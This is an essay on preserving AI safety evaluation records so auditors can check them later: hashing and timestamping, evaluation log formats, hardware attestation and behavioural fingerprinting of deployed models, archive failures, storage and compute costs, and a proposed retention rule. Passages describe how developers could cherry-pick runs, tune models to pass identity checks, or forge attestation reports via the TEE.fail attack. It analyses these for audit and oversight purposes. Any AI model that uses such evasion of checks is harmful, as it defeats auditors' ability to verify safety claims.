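The *OAIS Reference Model* requires an archive to get enough control over the material to preserve it. A developer that deposits encrypted files and keeps the only key probably hasn't given the archive enough control, because nobody could read the files if the developer closed. The archive must also make sure that its users can understand the material without help from the people who produced it. Transcripts full of a company's internal code names would fail this requirement, even if every hash matched.

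Outside reviewers can certify that an archive is well run. One scheme, CoreTrustSeal, has 16 requirements, all mandatory according to its *Trustworthy Data Repositories Requirements*, and its certificates last three years. ADP (2025), Slovenia's social science data archive, counted 263 repositories that had ever been certified, 133 of which had a valid certificate in November 2025. The scheme's home page listed 160 certified repositories around that time. By ADP's count, about half of the certificates had lapsed, but many of those repositories may have decided not to renew. A certificate is evidence about the archive's procedures and can't show that an evaluator deposited everything.

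### Proving that a record is old and unchanged

Suppose a model has a published score of 30 out of 100 on a set of hacking tasks and later breaks into a hospital's computers. The developer hands over evaluation transcripts in which the model looks harmless. An auditor will want to know whether the developer edited them after the break-in.

Two specifications describe nearly the same way to prove that a record is unaltered. *WACZ Signing and Verification*, by Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, covers packages of saved web pages, and Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *bag-nabit* extends BagIt for copies of public datasets. This approach could also be used for the hacking test.

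1. On the day of the test, the evaluator computes the SHA-256 hash of every file in the record.
2. The evaluator lists the file names and hashes in a manifest and computes the hash of the manifest. If $H$ is the hash function and $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the files, the result is

$$R = H\big(\text{name}_1, H(f_1), \dots, \text{name}_n, H(f_n)\big).$$

3. The evaluator signs $R$ with a private key that a certificate ties to its web domain or email address.
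4. The evaluator sends a hash of the signature to an outside timestamping service, which adds the current time, signs the result and sends it back.
5. Years later, the auditor computes all the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and $R$, and checks both signatures.

Because $R$ depends on every file, one signature covers the whole record. The table shows what the auditor would see if someone had tampered with the record.

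| What someone did | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Edited a transcript after the accident | The transcript doesn't match its hash in the manifest |
| Edited the transcript and the manifest | The manifest doesn't match the signature |
| Edited both and signed again | The new signature has no timestamp from before the accident |
| Left out an embarrassing run before step 1 | Nothing wrong |
| Invented a transcript before step 1 | Nothing wrong |

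The timestamp proves that the record existed by a certain date, and the hashes prove that nobody has altered it since. But the record may still be incomplete. If the developer ran the test five times, scored between 30 and 45, and packaged only the run that scored 30, every check would succeed. To reduce this doubt, the developer could timestamp a plan before the test, listing the tasks and the number of runs, so that an auditor could ask for the four missing runs.

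The record may also be false, since an invented transcript can be hashed just like a real one. Saved web pages have the same problem. Kreymer and colleagues explain that an ordinary secure connection leaves no proof of what a server sent, so readers have to trust whoever made the copy. Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* (2024) describes a prototype in which reputable institutions observe a web capture as it happens. An outside evaluator could play a similar role by watching a test and keeping an independent copy of the hashes.

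An evaluator can timestamp a record without revealing the tasks or transcripts, because the timestamping service receives only a hash. An auditor given the manifest and a single transcript can also confirm that the transcript was in the original record, without seeing the rest of it. Someone who sees the hash of a very short file may be able to guess its contents. If the file contains only a score, for example, they can hash every number from 0 to 100 until one matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

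Proof that a record is unaltered can become less reliable as hash functions weaken and certificates expire. BagIt lets an archive add a second manifest with a stronger hash function without changing the first. The archive should add this manifest and get a new timestamp for the result while the old hash function is still secure. If it waits until people can forge files that match the old hashes, the new timestamp won't show that the files were unaltered before it was issued.

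The Harvard Library Innovation Lab uses its tool on a large scale to copy the files linked from data.gov, the US government's data catalogue. Since February 2025 it has updated the collection daily, giving each new download of a dataset its own version number. It collects only files that the catalogue links to directly, so it misses datasets that can be reached only through an introductory web page. A signed copy of a catalogue entry may therefore be authentic but lack the data a researcher wants.

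### Formats made for AI tests

BagIt can package any files, so it can't ensure that an evaluator kept the right ones. Formats made for AI evaluations help more with this. A log from Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, records the task, model name, settings and code version, along with the messages, tool calls and score for each attempt. An auditor can use this log to inspect most tests and rescore many of them.

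An Inspect log isn't enough for a full rerun because it doesn't contain the model's weights, the provider's hidden instructions or the image of the target machine. By default, it also omits most of the raw requests. The log is an ordinary file that its owner can edit, so an evaluator would still need to hash and timestamp it to prove its age.

Shared formats let readers compare results from different testing tools. *Every Eval Ever*, for example, can convert Inspect logs into a common format, but it doesn't require results for individual tasks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines data from *Every Eval Ever* with descriptions of benchmarks and models. Its cards show what a headline score measured and who reported it. For a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, the card shows that the score was for accuracy on the advanced part of a version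 called MATH-500, and that the company Artificial Analysis reported it.

The cards then flag possible problems with each result. They show whether basic settings are missing, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score and whether other reports disagree with it. They don't give grades, and evaluators don't have to fill in every field.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, was missing from 93.9%. No result from tests of agents gave the plan and limits of the evaluation.

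Developers and outsiders both reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries gave 16.6% of them on average. These figures cover only what reached the database, partly through automatic collection from leaderboards. The database might lack settings that a developer published only in a PDF, so developers probably disclosed somewhat more than the figures show.

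Outside checks were also rare, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 (52%) had scores that differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. That threshold does not account for random variation between runs, which may explain some of the differences.

A card with no warning about reproducibility wouldn't be enough to rerun the evaluation, because the check doesn't cover the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), the hardware or whether the same input always gives the same output. The cards have a field for whether a model or benchmark has been retired, but it was empty on every card in the collection.

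Standardizing model names can also hide which version was tested. Reuel and colleagues treat "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as possible names for one model, and their software maps such variants to a single identifier. This helps readers gather scattered results. But GPT-4's March and June 2023 snapshots behaved very differently on some tests, so an auditor should check the original record for the exact name.

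### Proving which model answered

Even a careful log usually identifies the model only by the name the provider reported. Hardware attestation could provide evidence of which model ran. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine shouldn't be able to read or change. When the environment starts, it records hashes of the weights and the serving configuration. It then signs each answer with a key that the hardware ties to that configuration.

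An auditor can check the signature on a report without seeing the model's weights. If the evaluator saved a signed report with each hacking transcript, the auditor can later compare it with one from the product on sale. If the two reports match, the same configuration produced both answers. Saved reports would have shown regulators which version of Grok produced the sexualised images.

A mismatch would be much less informative. Ristea and Mavroudis say that any change to the served configuration produces a different report, and providers change serving software often, so an auditor might see a mismatch after a harmless update. Separate hashes for the weights, the hidden instructions and the safety filters would make it easier to tell which part had changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want attestation to cover the state of any document store the model could search, since a changed document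 can change the answer. They note that the EU AI Act's record-keeping rules point towards attestation but don't define it.

Attestation requires some trust in the provider to set up the environment correctly and run it honestly. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation offers no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Attackers can also defeat the hardware's protections. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted attestation keys from a server with Intel's protected hardware, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key could sign false reports. The attack needs physical access to the server, which a provider has if it runs its own data centres.

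Large-scale use of attestation would also be expensive, because it would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI services. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method that could let a provider prove it used a particular model without revealing anything else about it. Neither method keeps the model available. If the model has been deleted, an auditor could use an attestation report to identify it but couldn't test it.

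Behavioural fingerprinting lets an outsider check for changes to a service without the provider's help. The outsider sends a set of questions at the time of the evaluation, saves the answers, and later checks whether the service still answers the same way. If an update changes the answers to 1% of possible questions, and the answers otherwise never vary, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen questions all miss the change is $0.99^n$. This is about 37% for 100 questions and 0.7% for 500. Real answers vary even without an update, so the tester would need many more questions or repeated runs.

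The outsider has to trust that the provider isn't tuning new versions to pass the test. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions secret and sending the questions from different accounts and locations, with different patterns of use, so that they look like normal traffic. They would publish the other questions so that anyone can repeat the check. If the answers to the public questions stay the same while those to the secret ones change, the provider may have adapted to the test.

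Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for high-stakes regulatory decisions and fingerprinting for research, where the usual concern is a routine update rather than deliberate deception. Most safety evaluations fall between the two, since a developer has a reason to conceal a change that makes its model look more dangerous. Until providers offer attestation, an evaluator can at least save a behavioural fingerprint on the day of the test, which can't be done once the model is no longer available.

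### How web archives fail

Some web pages are hard to save. Gettysburg College's library guide warns that Perma.cc doesn't capture interactive content. An archived leaderboard may therefore show an empty table if its rankings load only after the reader chooses a category. The evaluator should download the underlying data as well, or at least save a screenshot. Saved pages can also contain minor technical errors, which Starling Lab says are a considerable challenge to their reliability in legal investigations.

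Other pages are missing because their owners have blocked archives. In August 2025, Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive from saving most of its site, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the Wayback Machine. The *New York Times* has also blocked the Archive's crawler. AI developers can usually avoid this problem with their own reports by letting archives save them. The problem is more serious for evidence on other people's sites, such as users' first complaints about a model or a blog post from which an agent copied the solution to a hacking task. An evaluator who finds such a page in a transcript should save it immediately, because there may be no public copy later.

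Archives can also alter the pages they hold. In February 2026, editors of the English-language Wikipedia decided to stop using archive.today, a popular site for saving web pages, and to remove roughly 695,000 links to it. The site had directed its visitors' browsers to flood a blogger's website with traffic. While discussing this, the editors found that archive.today had inserted the blogger's name into saved pages.

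A reader with only archive.today's copy of such a page could not easily have noticed the change. A hash and timestamp made at capture and stored elsewhere would have revealed it, and a second archive's copy might have too. For a safety report, the developer, the evaluator and an independent library could each keep the same signed package, so that if one of them changed the record, the others could prove it.

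## What preservation costs

Storing the files from a safety evaluation for ten years is cheap, even with several copies and the model's weights included. The main expenses are staff to check and redact the record and computers to run an old model. A developer could store a very large model for ten years for less than $1,000, but keeping it ready for auditors for that long could cost millions.

### Storage prices in 2026

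Cloud companies sell cheap "cold" storage for files that customers rarely open. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $0.00099 per gigabyte a month for its cheapest kind, or about $12 per terabyte a year. Customers pay extra to retrieve files and wait about twelve hours for them. *Internet Archive's Storage* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog by the digital preservation specialist David Rosenthal, gives a cost of just under $160,000, or $160 per terabyte, for writing a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) to Amazon's cold storage, keeping it for ten years and reading it all back.

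Cold storage would suit evaluation records, since years may pass before anyone asks for one. Rosenthal mentions that Facebook expected to retrieve data from its coldest storage mainly in response to subpoenas, and a subpoena is also a likely reason for retrieving the records of an old safety test.

Evaluators can store public files for free on Zenodo, which accepts up to 50 GB and 100 files per record. They can request a one-time extra 100 GB, according to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo*. Dryad, a similar archive, charges €670 for a deposit of 10 to 50 GB, according to the CERN & Society Foundation. Storing three copies of 50 GB would cost less than $2 a year at Amazon's price, so most of Dryad's charge must pay for other things, such as staff.

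Saving web pages costs little too. Perma.cc is free for courts and academic libraries, and offers individuals 10 links for $10 a month. A safety report and ten linked task descriptions would exceed that limit by one link. For larger or interactive sites, Webrecorder's *Flexible Pricing for Your Needs* lists subscriptions from $30 to $120 a month. The $30 plan can save up to 2,000 pages at a time.

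### Paying for ten years in advance

A developer may go bankrupt before a ten-year retention period ends, so it may be safer to pay for all the storage at the start. Suppose the first year costs $P$, prices fall by a share $k$ each year, and the money earns interest at a rate $r$ until the archive needs it. The sum needed today for $T$ years is

$$E = P \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(\frac{1-k}{1+r}\right)^t.$$

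Each term is the amount to set aside now for one year's bill. Storing one terabyte at Amazon's price costs $12 a year. If that price doesn't change and the money earns 3% interest, $11.31 set aside today covers the third year's bill, and about $105 covers all ten years.

Disk space used to fall in price quickly, so long-term storage cost much less than you would expect from the first year's bill. In 2026 disk prices were rising. Western Digital, a major hard disk maker, charged 28% more per terabyte in the quarter to early October than a year earlier, according to *西部数据电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on the company's earnings call. Its rival Seagate had been cutting its cost per terabyte by about 15% a year, but the reduction has slowed to around 5%. Seagate has also already allocated most of its supply of data-centre disks through 2028, according to *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026).

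The rise may not last. Western Digital's managers thought it could slow after three or four more quarters (Compton, 2026, *Western Digital Earnings*), and Toshiba plans to double its hard disk output (Moadel, 2026, *Seagate Tumbles 10%, Western Digital Drops 7%*).

Amazon's cold-storage price in September 2026 was a dollar per terabyte a month, the same as StorageNewsletter (2019) gives for the service's launch. Amazon had passed on neither the increase nor the earlier savings, so customers should start by assuming flat prices rather than falling ones. The table compares the two assumptions, with costs shown as multiples of the first year's cost, at 3% interest.

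| Yearly price change | Ten years | For ever |
|---|---|---|
| 15% fall | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 5% fall | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| No change | 8.8 | 34.3 |
| 10% rise | 13.7 | No sum is enough |

If prices rose 28% after the first year and then stayed flat, the ten-year multiple would be 11.0. For a ten-year record, even a bad price forecast would probably change the bill by a factor of two or three.

Promising permanent storage is much riskier. Figshare, a research archive, charges once for large datasets and says this covers storing them "ad infinitum". The Internet Archive's Vault service, which about 50 organisations were using in 2024 (Bailey, 2024), also charges a one-time price. If an archive sets such a price expecting storage to become 15% cheaper each year, and storage costs then stay flat, it will have collected only about a sixth of what it needs.

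### Transcripts, containers and weights

The transcripts of a large agent evaluation take up little storage space. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard released logs from 21,730 runs, containing about 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At four bytes per token, that is about 10 GB of text. The calculation below allows 100 GB because full logs may also contain screenshots and repeated copies of the same conversation.

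Suppose the container images for each of the 100 hacking tasks take up 10 GB, or 1 TB in total. The real total could be much smaller because many images share the same basic software, but a task that simulates a whole company network could need far more than 10 GB.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. With three copies of everything, the storage costs at Amazon's price are as follows.

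| Record | Size of one copy | First year | Ten years, prices fall 15% a year | Ten years, flat prices | Ten years, prices rise 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 0.1 TB | $4 | $18 | $32 | $49 |
| Task containers | 1 TB | $36 | $176 | $316 | $493 |
| Model weights | 2 TB | $72 | $352 | $633 | $985 |

These figures leave out the cost of reading the files back. At Rosenthal's $160 per terabyte, which includes that cost, the three copies of the weights would cost $960 before interest. Spreading the copies among several companies would also be safer, though companies other than Amazon may charge more. Even at ten times Amazon's price, storing the weights for ten years would cost only about $6,300.

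Deleting the transcripts of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs would save roughly $32 but discard the results of an experiment that cost about $40,000.

### Storing a model and running it

Running a model is much more expensive than storing it because the weights have to be in the memory of specialised chips. An Nvidia H200, a chip widely used for this, has 141 GB of memory. Fifteen would be just enough to hold 2 TB of weights, but the model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and the chips usually come in servers of eight. A realistic minimum is therefore two servers, or 16 chips.

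Rental prices vary, so take $3 per chip per hour as an illustration. Keeping the model running all year would then cost

$$16 \times \$3 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \approx \$420{,}000,$$

nearly 6,000 times the $72 needed to store three copies of the weights. Over ten years, with flat rents and 3% interest, the sum needed today would be about $3.7 million. A rent of $2 or $5 per hour would change the yearly cost to $280,000 or $700,000, which is still far more than the cost of storage. The developer could halve the number of chips by compressing the weights to one byte each, but then the auditor would be testing a slightly different model.

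The cost also rises as a company retires more models. OpenAI has scheduled 14 language models for shutdown between December 2026 and April 2027. If each had a trillion parameters, keeping all 14 running would cost about $5.9 million a year, while storing three copies of each would cost about $1,000. OpenAI has not disclosed the models' sizes, and several are probably much smaller.

Reloading a model only when an auditor asks for it avoids most of this expense. Renting 16 chips for a week would cost about $8,100, and retrieving one copy of the weights from Amazon would cost about $40, plus any network charges. Two engineers spending a week setting up the model and helping the auditor, at $100 an hour each, would add $8,000. The total, about $16,000, is a lot for an independent researcher but very little for a company that trains models of this size. Reloading would cost as much as renting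 the chips all year only if auditors asked for about 26 separate weeks of access a year.

The auditor would have to wait for the model to be retrieved, which seems acceptable for an investigation that may take months. The University of Edinburgh, for example, warns users of its long-term storage service that deposits of more than one terabyte may take several days to retrieve.

### Staff and other costs beyond storage

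University archives have found that disk space is a small part of the cost of looking after files. APTrust (2026), which stores digital collections for American academic libraries, studied its full costs after years of losing money on storage. Its fee of $20 per terabyte a year for "deep archive" storage covered 25.9% of the cost, which implies a full cost of about $77. Much of the rest went on monitoring, security, databases and technical support. If APTrust pays about what Amazon charges for one copy, disk space accounts for about 15% of the $77.

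Even that figure leaves out most of APTrust's staff, whom members pay for through a separate membership fee. Under new prices that take effect in 2027, a library with 20 TB in deep archive will pay $25,000 for membership, which includes the first 10 TB, and $800 for the other 10 TB. Storage fees will therefore make up about 3% of its bill. This split is only a rough guide to how much of the cost is staff time, because the membership fee also pays for community events and other operating costs.

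Texas Digital Library's *Costs (Preservation)* similarly lists fees for regular members of $2,500 a year for the preservation service and $1,000 to join it, but only $50 a year for each extra terabyte in one of Amazon's cold-storage classes.

Storage is a more significant cost for an archive that many people use every day. Software Heritage, the archive of public source code, has about 20 staff (*Activity Report 2025*) and a collection that has reached two petabytes (Software Heritage, 2026). At an assumed €70,000 per person, the staff would cost €1.4 million a year. Two petabytes would cost about $24,000 a year in Amazon's cold storage but about $500,000 in storage that readers can use immediately, which is still less than the cost of staff.

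Redaction could easily cost more than the original evaluation. If a person spent ten minutes checking each of the 21,730 transcripts for dangerous instructions, private data and trade secrets, the work would take about 3,600 hours and cost $362,000 at $100 an hour. Few evaluators would pay that. They could instead have a language model screen the transcripts and check a sample by hand, but a single missed recipe for a pathogen could do serious harm. Keeping the transcripts in a closed deposit avoids most of this work until someone asks to publish one.

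**Security** costs depend more on how dangerous the weights are than on their size. Each extra copy reduces the risk of losing the model but increases the risk of theft. A developer that already guards the weights of its current models can probably protect an old one at little extra cost. An outside archive would need its own guards, access controls and specialist staff, whose salaries could easily be more than a thousand times the storage bill. The need for protection may decline if freely available models surpass the old one, but an old model without its safeguards could still be dangerous for years.

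**Old hardware and software** are harder to budget for. By 2036 it may be impossible to rent an H200, and the old serving software may not run on newer chips. Adapting it would cost about $16,000 if it took an engineer a month at $100 an hour. The engineer would also have to check that the model still behaves as it did in the original test, for example by using a behavioural fingerprint saved at the time.

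People who know how the test works may leave long before the retention period ends. Loading the model once a year and running a few tasks is one way to check that a record is still usable. Each check would cost about $2,000 for a day's rent of 16 chips and a day of an engineer's time, and ten yearly checks paid for in advance would cost about $17,000. That is 27 times the cost of storing the weights, but the checks would reveal a missing password or an outdated program while the people who could fix it may still be around.

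### Who pays now

Developers and evaluators already pay for most of the cheap items, when anyone does. Several of the expensive ones have no regular payer.

| Cost | Estimate, using the assumptions above | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|
| Storing transcripts and containers | $350 for ten years | Whoever ran the test, if they keep the files |
| Storing the weights | $630 for ten years | The developer, if it keeps them |
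| Loading the model once a year | $17,000 for ten years | The developer, if it chooses to |
| Reloading the model for an auditor | $16,000 a week | Whoever the developer and auditor agree on |
| Redacting transcripts by hand | $362,000 once | Whoever publishes them |
| Keeping the model running | $3.7 million for ten years | The developer until it retires the model |

Anthropic's pledge to keep the weights of its public models therefore costs little in storage. OpenAI offers dedicated capacity for some retired models, but the customer would pay to run them, probably hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for a model of the size in this example. A government or a large company could afford that, but most academic researchers and people harmed by a model could not.

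Public archives rely heavily on subsidies. In the year to June 2025, APTrust collected $35,313 in storage fees and spent more than $103,000 on cloud services. Its host, the University of Virginia, had long covered the gap but recently reduced its support. APTrust is now using its reserves until higher fees take effect. It says the reserves are also large enough to fund an orderly closure and return all its members' files if necessary.

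Software Heritage is also still working out how to fund itself long term. It depends on the Inria Foundation, which hosts it, and on sponsors such as the French research organisation CNRS, which agreed to contribute €100,000 a year. A French government fund gave it €450,000 for 2020 to 2023, according to Ouvrir la Science's *Research Data Alliance and Software Heritage supported by SCOSS* (2024). SCOSS, which raises money for open research services, set a target of €900,000 for the archive, but SCOSS's undated *Helping secure the vital infrastructure on which open science depends* lists only €133,750 raised.

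AI developers that deposit public test code with Software Heritage, or transcripts with Zenodo, pass part of the preservation cost to universities, research bodies and taxpayers. The amount is small for a single test but would be larger if every developer deposited every version of every test. An archive that had to restrict access to dangerous material would also need money for security and for staff to decide who may see it.

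## A preservation requirement for evaluations, and the objections to it

Most of an evaluation record costs little to store, so a rule could require developers and evaluators to keep nearly all of it. The rule would need six clauses covering what to keep, when to freeze it, who keeps it, how long they keep it, how to log changes, and how to check that the record still works. It would apply whenever someone cites an evaluation in a public claim about a model's safety or in a submission to a regulator. Anyone who couldn't produce the record would have to withdraw the claim.

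### What to keep and when to freeze it

As with financial audit papers, the general standard could be that an experienced outsider should be able to follow what happened and check the result. For most tests, meeting this standard requires the following:

| Item | What the record should contain | Loss that makes it necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Complete files and target machines, or a hash and description of any task the holder had to delete | Dead contest servers, withdrawn datasets |
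| Results | The outcome of every attempt at every task | Lost tasks that leave only a range of possible scores |
| Transcripts | Full logs, including raw requests, failed calls and error messages | Cheating and refusals that a total hides |
| Scorer | Code, or the judge model's version and instructions | Hosted scorers that change or close |
| Settings | Scaffold, safeguards and network access as they were during the test | Missing scripts, accidental internet access |
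| Model identity | The name requested, the name the service reported and the date; from the developer, also hashes of the weights, hidden instructions and filters | Names that lead to different configurations |
| Cited pages | Dated copies of the report, the danger limit and every linked page | Link rot and content drift |

The table includes failed calls because of a problem in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026). Sarkar ranked eight models by how consistently they identified the rules and conditions in a prompt. About a month after the tests, the provider withdrew four of the models, but Sarkar could still recheck the analysis using 293 saved raw outputs. One headline figure turned out to depend on an unrecorded choice about how to merge repeated tests. A model's repeated runs agreed completely in 27.6% of cases under one reasonable rule and in 20.5% under another.

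The saved outputs from Sarkar's study don't show why one DeepSeek model never returned a usable answer. An earlier version of the study called the company's models inaccessible. The most likely cause is now Sarkar's software, which stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged slow answers as connection failures, but nobody can check because the model is no longer available. In a hacking test, the same fault would record slow successes as failures and make a model look safer than it is. The study also has no raw outputs for one of the ranked models, because its software couldn't save them at first. Evaluators should therefore test their record-keeping before the first run.

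The evaluator should freeze the record before anyone publishes the claim. That means timestamping the plan before the test, hashing and timestamping the finished record afterwards, and printing the final hash in the report.

### Who holds the record, and for how long

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the organisation running an AI system often has both the best evidence about it and an interest in the result. Their example is Waymo, whose mileage records made it possible to compare its self-driving cars' crash rates over 7.14 million driverless miles with rates for human drivers. Public crash databases alone couldn't support that comparison. Rather than dismissing such evidence, they want transparent methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

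The same reasoning applies to safety evaluations. The developer has to hold part of the record because nobody else has the weights and filters. The evaluator should keep its own copy of everything it may lawfully hold. For the most important claims, an independent archive should have a copy too, so that the evidence doesn't depend on two organisations that may both want to defend the original result.

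The retention period should start when the developer withdraws the model. In biomedical papers that used a model with a known retirement date, Wolfrath and colleagues found that the model was retired an average of 546 days (about 18 months) after publication. Many audits will therefore begin after the model is withdrawn. Keeping the evidence for five years after withdrawal would be enough for most claims, and ten years for the most important. The ten-year period would last until the European Commission's final deadline for fining a breach that ended when the model was withdrawn.

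Holders could add to the record but never overwrite it, so a correction would become a new dated version. A deletion or redaction would leave an entry with the item's number and hash, a harmless description, the result, the date, the reason and the name of whoever made the decision. LAION's detailed changelog is a better model for this than Stanford's list of unexplained modifications.

Finally, someone who didn't work on the evaluation should regularly open the record, rescore a random sample of tasks and write down what failed. Approval at publication isn't enough, as the software papers with undeserved "reusable" badges show.

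### Matching the duty to the claim

Applying every clause to every benchmark score would be wasteful. Reynolds borrows the principle from educational testing that a more ambitious claim needs more support, and adds that a report has to preserve the detail that later claims will need. A total score may be enough to say that one model did better than another on a given day, but it can't support a decision to release a model that might help people break into hospitals.

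Claims also differ in whether they report a danger or rule one out. Michaelov and colleagues note that a closed model's output is enough for an "existence proof", which shows only that a model can do something. An outsider who claims a model wrote a working attack program may therefore need just one genuine transcript. A developer who says the model can't write such a program has to explain all its failures, so the heaviest duties should fall on those who make reassuring claims.

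| What rests on the claim | What to keep | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a research finding | Results by task, outputs, settings, model name and date | The researcher or a free public archive | 5 years after publication |
| Customers' or regulators' general confidence in the model | Everything in the first table, with one usability check in the first year | Developer and evaluator | 5 years after withdrawal |
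| A decision to release the model | The same, plus the weights and a usability check every year | Developer, evaluator and independent archive | 10 years after withdrawal |

A developer might try to avoid the top grade by wording its claim vaguely. The top grade and the strictest duties should therefore apply whenever a worse result would have stopped or delayed the release, regardless of how the claim is worded.

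### Proposals already made

Several researchers have proposed parts of such a rule. Facchini wants every response from a hosted model to include the model name requested, the model that answered and its configuration. Auditors would keep a matching record of their own method, including the prompt, its hash, and the currency and rounding rules. This would settle many disputes about which model an evaluator tested. It wouldn't reveal every change, since Claude Fable 5.1 gave different answers five weeks apart while the service reported the same version.

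Facchini would also have organisations repeat an audit whenever the provider announces a retirement or a redirect, or the configuration's fingerprint changes. The first two triggers are practical, because providers usually date their announcements. The third would call for repeat audits almost constantly with OpenAI's current fingerprints, as Ristea and Mavroudis's measurements show. Providers don't generally date small changes to how they serve a model, so an organisation would also need scheduled checks, such as sending the model the same questions every month.

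Ristea and Mavroudis's proposal for verifiable identity would help most when an auditor tests a model before release. The auditor typically reaches the model through a special connection and later wants to know whether the public received the same system. The outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro left that question open. Hardware attestation could settle it but isn't yet practical at commercial scale, so the rule should start with published hashes of the weights, hidden instructions and filters. The hashes would identify these files but wouldn't prove that the files generated the transcripts.

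Michaelov and colleagues prefer open-weight models for research, but point out that openness alone doesn't preserve a model, since its owner may update it or take it down. They advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded the files and, if possible, to store a copy. Choosing an open-weight model has little downside for a judge model, but requiring open weights may be unacceptable for the model under test, because publishing a dangerous model's weights would create a much greater risk than a test that can't be checked.

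Another option is to give researchers access to retired closed models. Sarkar cites a 2024 comment by Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich, who could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. For claims in the top grade, a rule could require the developer to reload the old weights within, say, 60 days of an approved request and run the auditor's tests itself, so that the auditor would get results without holding the weights.

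A checklist for language-technology papers is a less demanding fallback. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers, of which 20,575 used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. About a third of those used at least one model that has since shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Under the checklist, authors should plan for a model's retirement in one of three ways: release the raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its score, or state that exact replication will be impossible.

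Merely stating that replication will be impossible may be acceptable in a research paper, but it shouldn't be enough to justify a release. If the evaluator also runs an open-weight substitute on the same 100 hacking tasks, a later auditor can rerun it without access to the closed model. A very different score would suggest that the tasks or the environment had changed.

### Tests and transcripts that are risky to keep

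Test questions lose much of their value once models have trained on them. If a developer publishes a set of 100 hacking tasks so that outsiders can check the score, the next generation of models may train on the answers. Experts then have to write new tasks, and scores on the old ones no longer show whether models are improving. A private archive is safer, but it still increases the number of people who could leak the files.

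The rule would require evaluators to keep the tasks, not to publish them. They could put the tasks in a closed deposit and publish only the hashes. Ristea and Mavroudis divide identity-checking questions into public and secret ones, and evaluators could divide their tasks the same way. Anyone could rerun the public tasks, and if a new model did much better on those than on equally hard secret ones, it had probably seen the answers.

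Closed deposits don't fully protect secret tests, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every task an outside evaluator sends. A duty to keep full transcripts could give the developer a permanent copy of the test. For secret tests, the evaluator and the archive should hold the transcripts, and the developer should keep only the hashes. The developer would have to delete its logs, and the evaluator would have little way to check that it had.

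Other records are dangerous. A log of a model designing a pathogen or breaking into widely used software could serve as instructions, whereas a log of a model solving an old contest puzzle is fairly harmless because the solution is often already public. The rule requires the most copies for evaluations of the most serious risks, which are likely to produce the most harmful transcripts.

For the most hazardous records, safety should take priority over extra copies. One secure facility could hold the full transcripts while the evaluator and the archive kept hashes, scores and harmless descriptions. An auditor with security clearance could open the full copy and check it against the hashes. The public would have to trust the auditor, and losing the only full copy would be serious. In extreme cases it may still be right to destroy the transcripts, and the deletion log would at least show that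 they had existed and who decided to destroy them.

Developers can also object that a complete record contains trade secrets. A competitor could learn from the scaffold and hidden instructions, and an attacker could study the filters to get around them. An archive with records from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies, and its staff might later work for one of those developers.

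Published hashes and closed deposits would limit the exposure. Ristea and Mavroudis mention that zero-knowledge proofs could also show that a computation stayed within declared settings. But an auditor may have to examine how a filter works to judge whether it was adequate. The regulator or the archive should choose that auditor after hearing the developer's objections, because a developer with a veto could exclude its critics.

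A holder who gives out a redacted version should include a log of each redaction's position and length, the type of information removed, and the reason. An auditor could then see whether the redactions were scattered or covered nearly all the runs in which the model succeeded, and could ask the regulator to open those passages.

### Personal data and the order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI raised a conflict between keeping evidence and deleting personal data. The *Times* and other news organisations wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In January 2025, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs. She asked instead whether the company could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted to delete.

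By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would preserve its output logs without an order. Wang (2025) then ordered it, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users asked or privacy laws required it to delete. The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people, as well as businesses, schools and governments.

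OpenAI's argument is a serious objection to any broad retention rule, because people may have confided in a chatbot on the understanding that they could delete the conversation. Wang replied at a hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the logs wouldn't become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). That limits the harm, but users still lose the control they expected.

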